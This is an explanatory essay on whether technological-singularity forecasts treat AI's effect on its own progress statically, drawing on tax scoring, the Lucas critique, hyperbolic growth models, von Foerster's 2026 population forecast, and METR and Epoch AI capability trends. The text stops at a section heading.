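# Do forecasts of a technological singularity account for AI's effect on its own progress?

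## Static analysis and the growth equation behind singularity forecasts

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, and artificial intelligence in particular, improves so fast that human affairs cannot carry on as before. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Sandberg's 2010 paper *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term, including the arrival of machines smarter than people, a horizon past which nobody can predict anything, and progress that becomes infinite (which few people, if any, find plausible). In many forecasts, AI helps to build better AI, which helps more in turn, and progress speeds up until it grows faster than any exponential trend, meaning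 any trend that grows by the same percentage every year.

Singularity forecasts rely on feedback, but they may still be static in the sense that they extend a curve while holding fixed something that AI itself would change. A forecaster can let one quantity respond and hold several others fixed, and the answer may depend heavily on which ones.

### A tax forecast with and without a response

The vocabulary comes from economics. Static analysis works out an effect while holding fixed other quantities that would in fact respond. Dynamic analysis lets those quantities respond and feed back. (Programmers also say "static analysis" for inspecting code without running it, which is unrelated.)

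Capital gains tax illustrates the difference. Americans pay it when they sell an asset that has gone up in value, so they can delay the tax by not selling, and a gain held until death is never subject to income tax. The US Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options* (2026) estimates how much revenue raising the rate from 20 to 25 percent would have brought in during 2025.

Capital gains tax revenue is the tax rate times the gains that people realise by selling. A static estimate assumes that sales stay the same when the rate changes, so raising the rate by a quarter raises revenue by a quarter, adding $69.4 billion to roughly $278 billion. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which produces Congress's official estimates, assumes that realised gains would fall by about 14 percent. Revenue would then be 1.25 × 0.856 = 1.07 times what it was, an increase of $19.6 billion. Under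 the strongest response in the published studies, realised gains would fall by 21 percent. Revenue would then be 1.25 × 0.787 = 0.98 times what it was, a loss of $4.6 billion.

The static figure is too high, but the official dynamic figure may be too low. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Joint Committee overstates how much taxpayers respond. In the long run people cannot realise more gains than their assets have accrued, which limits how many sales the tax can be holding back. An estimate at that limit gives $43.6 billion, more than twice the official number.

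The strength of the response can matter more than whether a forecaster includes one. The Congressional Research Service's *Limits to Capital Gains Feedback Effects* (1991) describes a proposed tax cut with a static cost of about $90 billion over six years. The Joint Committee and the Treasury both made dynamic forecasts, which allowed for changed behaviour, but the Committee expected a loss of $10.6 billion and the Treasury expected a gain of $9.5 billion.

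People also have a good reason to keep making static estimates, because the static number is often the one they can measure. When Britain cut its top income tax rate from 50 to 45 percent, the estimated cost was only £100 million. The cut would have cost £3 billion if nobody changed their behaviour, but changes in behaviour were expected to offset £2.9 billion of that. The research institute IFS (2022) considered the £3 billion figure reasonably well known and the £2.9 billion figure very uncertain. Including the behavioural response therefore made the estimate more realistic but much less certain.

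An analysis can also be partly static. The Congressional Research Service's *Dynamic Scoring for Tax Legislation* explains that official US revenue estimates include many changes in behaviour but hold the size of the economy constant, while "dynamic scoring" lets the economy change as well. Letting the economy change raised the estimated cost of the large US tax law of 2025, even though tax cuts are supposed to produce growth. According to *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion*, a note from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, official forecasters expected growth to take $280 billion off deficits through 2034 and higher interest rates to add $405 billion.

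### The Lucas critique

In the tax forecasts, analysts held a quantity fixed. A subtler mistake is to hold the relation between quantities fixed. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments then used to compare policies. Economists estimated the models' coefficients from past data, then changed the policy in the equations and simulated the result. But the coefficients summarised decisions that people had made under the old policy. People decide differently under a new policy, so the coefficients change and the simulation no longer matches the economy.

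Lucas's clearest numerical case is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The standard method treated any credit as permanent. Lucas instead assumed that companies know the credit comes and goes, staying off for five years on average and then on for one. A company that sees the credit today then has good reason to buy before it disappears. He calculated that the credit would move investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, and about 7 times as much in the extreme case of a credit that is always brief and frequently repeated. These figures are rough, and he expected the 4.5 to shrink somewhat under a more realistic account of how long companies take to adjust. Even so, treating the relation between the credit and investment as fixed made the forecast several times too small in this case.

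The same argument undermined a famous trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In past data, higher inflation went with higher output and lower unemployment, and models built on those data implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently low by keeping inflation permanently high. In the alternative model that Lucas set out, inflation raises output only when it surprises people. Data from a period of steady policy would still show what looks like a stable trade-off, but it would disappear once a government tried to use it.

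A good track record does not protect any forecaster from this problem. Lucas granted that the models of the day predicted the next few quarters well, partly because their users kept re-tuning them to recent errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence of how well they would predict after a change of policy.

The measured trends in AI progress come mostly from years in which people did nearly all of the research, so relations estimated in those years may shift if AI takes over much of that work. This resembles Lucas's argument only loosely. His coefficients moved because people act on what they expect. Expectations affect how much money and computing power companies and investors put into AI, but not how hard it is to find a better algorithm. Lucas also mentioned in a footnote that technological change by itself makes coefficients drift, which is probably closer to the AI case than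 his main argument is.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic case for runaway AI in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

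Good's argument is not static, since the output of each round becomes the input to the next, but it doesn't specify the size of the improvements. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, the next improvement is 5 percent, the one after that is 2.5 percent, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, forever, yet the total improvement levels off at about 21 percent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, single out Good's word "unquestionably" for this reason. The explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs into a bottleneck. A forecast therefore needs a number for how strongly today's level of AI drives the next improvement.

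### The growth equation

A simple equation with such a number in it lies behind many of the forecasts:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is some measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. Raising A by one percent makes progress about p percent faster, so the growth exponent p is what economists call an elasticity. The constant k covers everything else that affects the speed of progress, such as computing power and human staff.

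Choosing a measure for A is hard because there is no agreed scale of intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of this feedback, notes that recent models often avoid the problem by using efficiency instead. AI becomes more efficient when it needs less computing power to do the same task. Strictly speaking, such a model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of AI labour, and does not directly describe an explosion of intelligence. The paper treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

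Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is exactly 1, and rises if p is above 1. In the last case, the higher rate makes A grow faster, which raises the rate further.

Solving the equation takes one step of calculus. Measure A in multiples of its starting level, so that A = 1 at time zero. Collect the A terms on one side, integrate, and for any p other than 1 the result is

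A(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1−p))

while for p = 1 it is the ordinary exponential, A(t) = e^(kt).

With p below 1, the expression in square brackets grows steadily and A follows a power of time. It grows without limit but ever more slowly in percentage terms. A value of p = 0.5 gives growth with the square of time, and p = 0 gives a straight line. With p above 1, the factor (1 − p) is negative, so the bracket shrinks. It reaches zero at a definite moment, and since the outer power is now negative too, A goes to infinity at that moment. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and the curve leading up to it is hyperbolic growth. The date is

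T = 1/((p − 1)k)

With a starting growth rate of k = 0.5 per year and p = 1.5, T = 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 years. The table compares this curve with two others that start from the same level at the same speed.

| Years from start | A with p = 0.5 | A with p = 1 | A with p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
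| 4 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 14 months, the second 10, and the third 7. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 1.

After a year the three curves stand at 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8. Noise in any real measure of AI could easily hide differences that small, so early data do little to show which curve the world is on. The singularity date is also very sensitive to p. With the same starting speed, lowering p from 1.5 to 1.1 moves T from 4 years to 20. At p = 1.05, T is 40 years, and at p = 1 the singularity never comes. When p is this close to 1, a forecaster who can measure it only to within about 0.1 can't really predict a date.

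The equation is only one convenient way to model the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues get the same three regimes without assuming that the power is constant. They add up the strength of every route by which a higher A speeds up further progress, and check whether the total is above or below 1. Other equations allow growth that eventually outpaces every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time.

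### What a blow-up date means

No measurable quantity becomes infinite, and people who use these models know it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. Modellers treat T as the time by which the equation must stop applying, because something it leaves out must take over before then. Physicists treat singularities in their own models the same way. Sandberg cites work describing them as idealisations that foreshadow a change of regime, and complains that the word "singularity" has encouraged people to dismiss the subject as unphysical.

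Some growth economists rule out p above 1 because they hold that a plausible model must never produce infinite knowledge in finite time. Sandberg answers that this demands too much of a simplified model, which can describe present and near-future growth well even if it fails later. People accept exponential models of population on the same basis, although no population grows exponentially forever.

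That reply seems right, but the worked example shows that a ceiling might offer little reassurance. Suppose AI can never become more than 1,000 times as capable as it was at the start. If growth followed the curve all the way to that ceiling, it would get there after about 3.87 years, a little over six weeks before the supposed infinity. A real limit would probably start to bend the curve earlier than that, perhaps much earlier, but we can't work out when from the fact that nothing is infinite. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 forecast had world population becoming infinite on 13 November 2026, but Sandberg notes that growth left the hyperbolic curve decades earlier, around the 1970s.

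### Three forms of the charge

With the equation in hand, the charge of static analysis splits into three, and they point to different mistakes.

The first charge is omitted feedback, meaning that a forecaster extends AI's past growth rate without letting AI change the inputs that drive it. If the feedback is real and positive, the forecast will be too slow. For example, if growth actually followed p = 1.5, a forecaster using the exponential in the table would predict a value of 4.5 after three years, but the actual value would be 16. This charge applies best to plain trend extrapolation. It mostly doesn't apply to a model built on Good's loop, because that model already includes the feedback.

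The second form, constant feedback strength, does apply to such models. The forecaster includes the loop but treats p as a fixed number. Cunningham and colleagues warn against this because the elasticities can change, so acceleration that sustains itself at one time need not do so later. Suppose p is 1.5 for the first two years, until A reaches 4, and then drops to 0.5 because the easier improvements have run out. If the speed of growth doesn't jump at the changeover, A is 9 after three years and 16 after four. A forecaster who kept p at 1.5 would have predicted 16 and infinity, which is far too high, while one who left the feedback out altogether would have predicted 4.5 and 7.4, which is too low. Both forecasts can fairly be called static. Fixing p can also make a forecast too slow if the feedback is getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues think it has been lately.

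In the third form, the forecaster models one loop and holds some other input fixed, usually computing power, which means treating k as a constant in the equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the standard justification that computing power can be treated as constant if AI's efficiency improves much faster than anyone can add computing power. This is a sensible approximation when that condition holds. Holding inputs fixed is also legitimate for testing what the loop could do unaided. Cunningham and colleagues do this when they define self-sustaining acceleration as AI speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Such a test becomes a static forecast only if somebody reads the result as a prediction of what will happen.

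Holding an input fixed can make the forecast too slow or too fast, depending on how the input would have changed. If better AI brings in money that buys more chips, a model with fixed computing power leaves out a second positive feedback loop and forecasts progress that is too slow. If an input is scarce, the forecast can be too fast. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if a thousand times as much AI labour has to share the same chips, most of that labour may sit idle. A model with constant k and constant p cannot represent this limit. Suppose the available chips can support progress of at most 4 units a year, a speed that the p = 1.5 curve reaches at the end of year two. From then on, A grows linearly, reaching 8 after three years and 12 after four, when the model without this limit has a singularity.

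Tax forecasters have made the same kind of choice. For the 2025 US tax law, CRFB reports, the Tax Foundation counted the growth the law would produce and found that this feedback cut the law's cost by $1 trillion. The estimate left out the effect of the added debt on interest rates and growth. The official forecasters included more of the feedback and found that it added $125 billion to the cost.

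## World population: a hyperbolic forecast whose date has passed

Von Foerster's forecast that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 is a good test case because it included feedback and its date has passed. The world had a little over 8 billion people on that day.

Von Foerster published the forecast in *Science* in 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fellow engineers at the University of Illinois. Demographers usually expected crowding to slow growth, because more people compete for the same food and land. That assumption gives an S-shaped curve that levels off, which fits fruit flies in a milk bottle quite well. The three engineers thought people were different because they can communicate. A larger population can cooperate more effectively against hunger and other hazards, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

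### The curve and the record

They let the growth rate depend on a power of the population N, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates running from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. In terms of the growth equation, p is about 2.01, so the percentage growth rate was almost exactly proportional to population itself. The denominator reaches zero 87 percent of the way through 2026, which happens to be Friday the 13th of November. The exact day was presumably a joke, since the fit left an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way. But the curve matched two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of only about 7 percent.

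Umpleby records in *Papers on World Population* that *Science* printed two batches of letters about the article in 1961, and that the engineers replied in 1962 with "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". In demography, a projection is a calculation of what happens if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast includes the claim that they will. The 1960 article was a bit of both. The engineers wrote in its subtitle that population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two millennia. But they also wrote, with "considerable confidence", that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and that people would end up "squeezed to death" rather than starving.

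The table compares their formula with what happened. The actual figures up to 1980 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and each growth rate beside them is an average over the following decade.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
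| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% | about 1% |

For decades, world population was higher than the hyperbolic curve predicted. In 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1990 there were 5.3 billion people, while the curve predicted 5.0 billion. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* reports that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

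The growth rate fell below the forecast long before the population did. It peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). On the forecast curve, it would have kept rising. By 1980 growth was already slower than the curve, but the population was far enough ahead to stay above it for more than a decade.

The engineers had also argued that their method had a good record. With the population data of his own day, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. But each also had less time left before the date, and Charlemagne's error and Elizabeth's would both have been about a quarter of the time remaining. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for a random version of hyperbolic growth. Even if a forecaster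 knows every parameter, the uncertainty stays the same in proportion to the time remaining. A shrinking error bar around the date also assumes that the same process continues, so it couldn't have shown that the process was about to change.

### How more people produced more people

The 1960 article gave little explanation of why larger populations should grow faster, but the economist Kremer supplied a mechanism. A new technology costs the same to invent however many people use it, and one farmer's use of a better plough design does not stop others from using it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can benefit from all of them. Better technology produces more food from the same land. For most of history, people used the extra food to raise more children, until income per head fell back to the level at which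 population stops growing. The larger population then produced more ideas.

A little algebra shows that this loop produces hyperbolic growth. The model assumes that output is A × N^α, where A is the level of technology, N is population, and the amount of land is fixed. Income per head is then A × N^(α−1), which falls as population grows because α is less than 1. If population always adjusts until income per head returns to its old level, N is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Kremer takes α to be about two thirds, which makes N proportional to the cube of A. Technology that is 1 percent better therefore supports about 3 percent more people.

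Ideas arrive in proportion to the number of people, so technology grows at a rate gN, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows three times as fast as technology, which gives

dN/dt = 3gN²

This is the growth equation with p = 2, almost exactly what von Foerster's group had found by curve fitting.

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back a million years. He regressed the growth rate in each period on the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth per year, and population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The estimated growth rate at zero population was close to zero, as the model requires. The relation also held when he used only the data after 200 BC.

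A correlation like this could arise if technology sped up by itself and population followed. Kremer has a good argument against the simplest version of this explanation. If population had no effect on technology, the growth rate of technology would have to rise about eightfold every time technology doubled to match the population record. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate didn't rise by anything close to that much.

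He also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut several inhabited regions off from each other. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have moved ahead. By about 1500, when European ships restored contact, the regions looked like this:

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
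| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The regions ranked in the same order by level of technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, fire-making and stone tools with handles, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the population died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

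This is striking, but there are only five cases, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The model's numbers fit less well than its ranking. When Kremer set the strength of the population effect to reproduce the density of the Old World, the model gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the actual figure. It also needed an effect roughly six times as strong as his regressions on world data suggested. He attributes some of this to poor data and differences in land quality, but grants that the model itself may be partly wrong. The comparison supports the claim that larger populations advance faster, but it doesn't establish how much faster, which a forecaster needs to know to calculate a date.

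### Why the loop weakened

The simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to better technology, but people can have children only so fast. When Kremer lets population take time to respond, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow as the loop speeds up, and income per person rises. At low incomes, more income means more surviving children, but at high incomes it means fewer. Higher wages mean that parents, especially women, give up more income for the time they spend on children, and education also plays a part. So the same process that accelerated population growth made people rich enough to end the acceleration. Demographers call this shift to small families the demographic transition. Kremer notes that without it, his equation would also give an infinite population in finite time.

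The table of growth rates shows that in the 1960s the world's population grew by about 0.67 percent a year for each billion people alive. By 2020 that figure had fallen to about 0.13. Since 1970 the world has added very roughly 70 to 80 million people a year, and the growth equation gives a constant yearly addition when p is 0. The feedback had kept p near 2 for two thousand years, if the early estimates are right, but p then fell almost to 0 within a generation or so.

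Von Foerster and his colleagues did let population affect its own growth, so their mistake was constant feedback strength and not omitted feedback.

A change in one link was enough to weaken the feedback loop. People kept having ideas and output kept rising, but higher output no longer led to more people. One version of Kremer's model assumes that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, and he picks its parameters to match both ancient and modern growth. If population responds to technology as it once did, the model produces hyperbolic growth. If population instead grows by a fixed 1 percent a year, the same research equation produces steady technological progress of 2 percent a year. Whether such a loop explodes can therefore depend on whether higher output leads to more researchers, and it may do so again if the researchers are AI systems that companies can copy.

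The forecast was also biologically impossible. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* points out that even in ideal conditions, population can only roughly double in each generation. On the 1960 curve, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the forecast date, so with 25-year generations the curve would have broken this limit from around 1977. Growth actually turned down while it was still slower than one doubling per generation, so the biological limit isn't what stopped it. Someone who knew only about that limit could have predicted that the forecast would fail, but would have expected population to grow much further first.

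The engineers thought that lowering birth rates would require deliberate action. They called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold population at a chosen level, which meant cutting families to just above two children, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one proposal. Some governments later pushed birth rates down, most famously China's. But Kremer attributes much of the fall to parents responding to higher incomes, an effect the 1960 equation could not represent.

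### World output and the year 2047

Population no longer follows the hyperbolic curve, but the same idea is still applied to economic output, which had been accelerating even faster. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), world output rose roughly with the square of population until 1973, because a growing population also produced more per person. Since then, output growth has slowed less than population growth.

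Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His estimates start at $1.6 billion a year (4 million people living on $400 each) and end at $73.6 trillion. The fitted value of p is about 1.55, lower than for population but still well above 1.

Roodman's main advance was to let random shocks affect later growth. A simple curve fit treats a plague or a war as a temporary departure from the curve. In his model, an economy that loses a third of its people produces less, so it also grows more slowly afterwards, and the whole path shifts. He hoped that randomness might make infinite output possible without making it inevitable. But starting from the actual output of 2019, the model puts the median date of the explosion at 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never happens at about 1 in 10^69. That probability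 assumes that the form of the equation is right, and the population equation also looked very good in 1960.

Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to earlier data and using it to predict the next observation. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95 percent of the simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high. All four observations since 1990 were lower than predicted. Consecutive misses in the same direction suggest that the errors are not just due to chance. On a smooth curve with p = 1.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, the world economy would have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year.

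The curve has some basis in economic theory. In the economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, output depends on labour, capital, skills and technology. People reinvest part of output in capital and skills, but labour and technology grow at rates set outside the model, so growth settles to a steady rate. Roodman let output feed back into all four. Suppose the economy has one unit of each and produces one unit of output, and reinvestment then doubles everything. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvesting the same share of this larger output adds four units to each input, so each input triples and output rises ninefold, to 36, with growth speeding up further in each later round.

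Steady growth in Solow's model depends partly on holding technology fixed in the economist's sense, and Roodman is right that this leaves out a real response. But he also makes labour respond to output, a link that the demographic transition broke. He acknowledges that his model lets the amounts of labour and capital vary but "locks down the numbers that shape that evolution". He therefore treats 2047 as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and does not expect infinite output. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, the same equations give an explosion followed by a collapse.

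### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) disputes the evidence behind all of these curves. Most estimates of early populations are extremely unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend. A one-off jump from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well, and would give little reason to expect another acceleration. He also thinks Kremer overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times.

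The criticism of the data seems largely correct. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, agreed that the population estimate for the year 1 might easily be wrong by a factor of two. An error of a factor of 1.5 would undermine the claim that growth was faster in the next 1,500 years than before. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for gradual acceleration. The figures after 1500 are much more reliable, and in his view they fit a continuous acceleration far better than a few periods of constant growth.

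Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong thing. Garfinkel asked whether growth rates had risen in direct proportion to the size of the economy, which means p = 2, but a singularity needs only p above 1. The correction is fair, and it means evidence against Kremer's particular curve isn't automatically evidence against acceleration. But it doesn't make the ancient figures more reliable. Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on the accelerating pattern in his writing, later judged in *A note on historical economic growth* that the past data fit it reasonably but ambiguously.

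*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) offers the best-developed alternative to the smooth curve. It describes history as a few long periods of constant exponential growth. In Hanson's preferred version, the hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years, the farming economy took over around 4900 BC and doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 6.3 years once it fully dominates. The model's average error is 1.7 percent, while the best-fitting hyperbola has an average error of 10 percent and goes to infinity in 2004.

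Hanson's fit is less impressive than that comparison suggests, because it uses eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola needs only three. As Christiano also pointed out, a more flexible model will nearly always match past data more closely. Recent growth also fits Hanson's model poorly. The model placed the world in the middle of a slow transition to the industrial mode, with growth heading toward a doubling every six years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

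Growth could still explode even if its rate is constant within each period. Hanson supposes that a jump to faster growth becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. If the next jump resembles earlier ones, it would come within about a century, and the economy would then double every one to three weeks. Roodman adds that another jump could follow within days. But this extrapolation relies on only two or three earlier jumps, and on population estimates as weak as those behind the hyperbola.

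Roodman has since conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past, though he says he has seen no simple theory that would produce them. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) returns to the smooth model and again gets a median explosion date of 2047. He contrasts this with the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, partly because population growth is likely to slow or stop by 2100. He makes a good point that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. But the model still ties the growth rate to the size of the economy alone, so it treats extra output the same whether it leads to more children or to higher incomes and smaller families.

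## What extrapolated AI trend lines already contain

A measured trend already includes whatever feedback was operating while people measured it, even though a curve drawn against time has no term for AI. If chip designers used better computers every year, the slope includes that help. A forecaster who extends the line leaves out changes in the feedback, assuming that it keeps contributing to the same extent and that companies keep adding money, staff and chips as fast as before.

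### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can and 2045 for the Singularity.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line on his chart, but the points curved upward. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology in the trend, and he expected a sixth to replace them once transistors could shrink no further.

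Kurzweil thinks most other forecasters do something close to static analysis by assuming that progress will continue at today's pace. He argues that the pace doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

His equations do include feedback. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is computing power per dollar. Better knowledge gives better computers, so V = c₁W. Better computers also produce knowledge faster, so dW/dt = c₂V. Combining these gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. This is the growth equation with p = 1, and its solution is an ordinary exponential.

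To match the upward bend in his chart, Kurzweil adds the resources people devote to computing, N, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. He assumes that N grows exponentially. Knowledge then follows a double exponential, so its growth rate also grows exponentially. Knowledge still stays finite at every date, so his Singularity of 2045 is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, and he says that growth rates remain finite.

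The weak point is the assumption that N grows at the same rate whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg asks why better technology wouldn't enlarge the economy that pays for the computers, and notes that any such feedback would produce a finite-time singularity. Suppose knowledge starts out growing at 10 percent a year. If N grows by a fixed 5 percent a year, knowledge reaches 2.7 times its starting level after eight years and 3.7 times after ten. If N instead grows in proportion to knowledge, knowledge reaches 5 times its starting level after eight years and becomes infinite after ten.

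The roboticist Hans Moravec made this change in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He let both the number of computers and the power of each one grow with knowledge. Total computing power therefore rises with the square of knowledge, so p = 2.

Kurzweil considered values of p above 1 and rejected them because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thought a double exponential matched the data. Finite matter and energy only limit how long such a curve can last. The fit to past data is a better reason, but it doesn't explain why N should be unaffected by the growth it helps to cause. The charge of holding input fixed therefore applies to Kurzweil in a mild form, since his input follows a fixed path instead of staying constant. His feedback loop also has constant strength, because nothing in it makes knowledge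 harder to find.

### METR's time horizon

Kurzweil extrapolated hardware trends. Forecasters now more often extrapolate measures of what AI systems can do. One of the most widely used is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. One task is to speed up a Python program for testing financial trades, which takes a programmer about eight hours. METR then runs an AI model on the tasks and estimates its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives a time horizon of about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and around three hours for GPT-5, from 2025. That is a 5,400-fold increase, or a little over twelve doublings at roughly six months each.

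Time horizons allow comparisons between AI models many generations apart, but individual results are noisy. Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours in February 2026, more than double the previous record of 6.6 hours. GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day as Opus 4.6, reached 6.5 hours.

The measure also depends on the level of reliability a forecaster requires. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, scores on METR's older task set became so high that the 50 percent horizon was no longer reliable. At 80 percent reliability, the best public models still had a horizon of only a bit over an hour. By November 2026, METR's researchers were warning in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The measure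 has therefore become least reliable when a change in slope would matter most to anyone extending the line.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every AI model together, from whatever results exist. Two AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. The method makes no assumption about how capability grows over time or with computing power, so any trend in the index comes from the scores.

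The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two scores fix the scale for all other models. A straight line on the ECI doesn't mean that AI's underlying capability grows by equal amounts. If each added point takes about the same percentage increase in computing power, the line represents exponential growth in computing power.

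Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score among models without such reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and reports that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. More frequent model releases could make progress falsely appear to accelerate, so Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways for *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, and the main conclusions held in all of them.

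The line, extended to 12 November 2026, gives 168 points, with a 90 percent range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three days earlier, and Epoch's newsletter of 11 November put it at 174. That is about five months ahead of the line and just inside the top of the range. Epoch has also changed its method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*), so scores from before and after the change may not be exactly comparable.

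Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and its models score several points higher on it. Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November, a pace of about 23 points a year. An unreleased model from November scored 186.3.

### Why a model might beat the line

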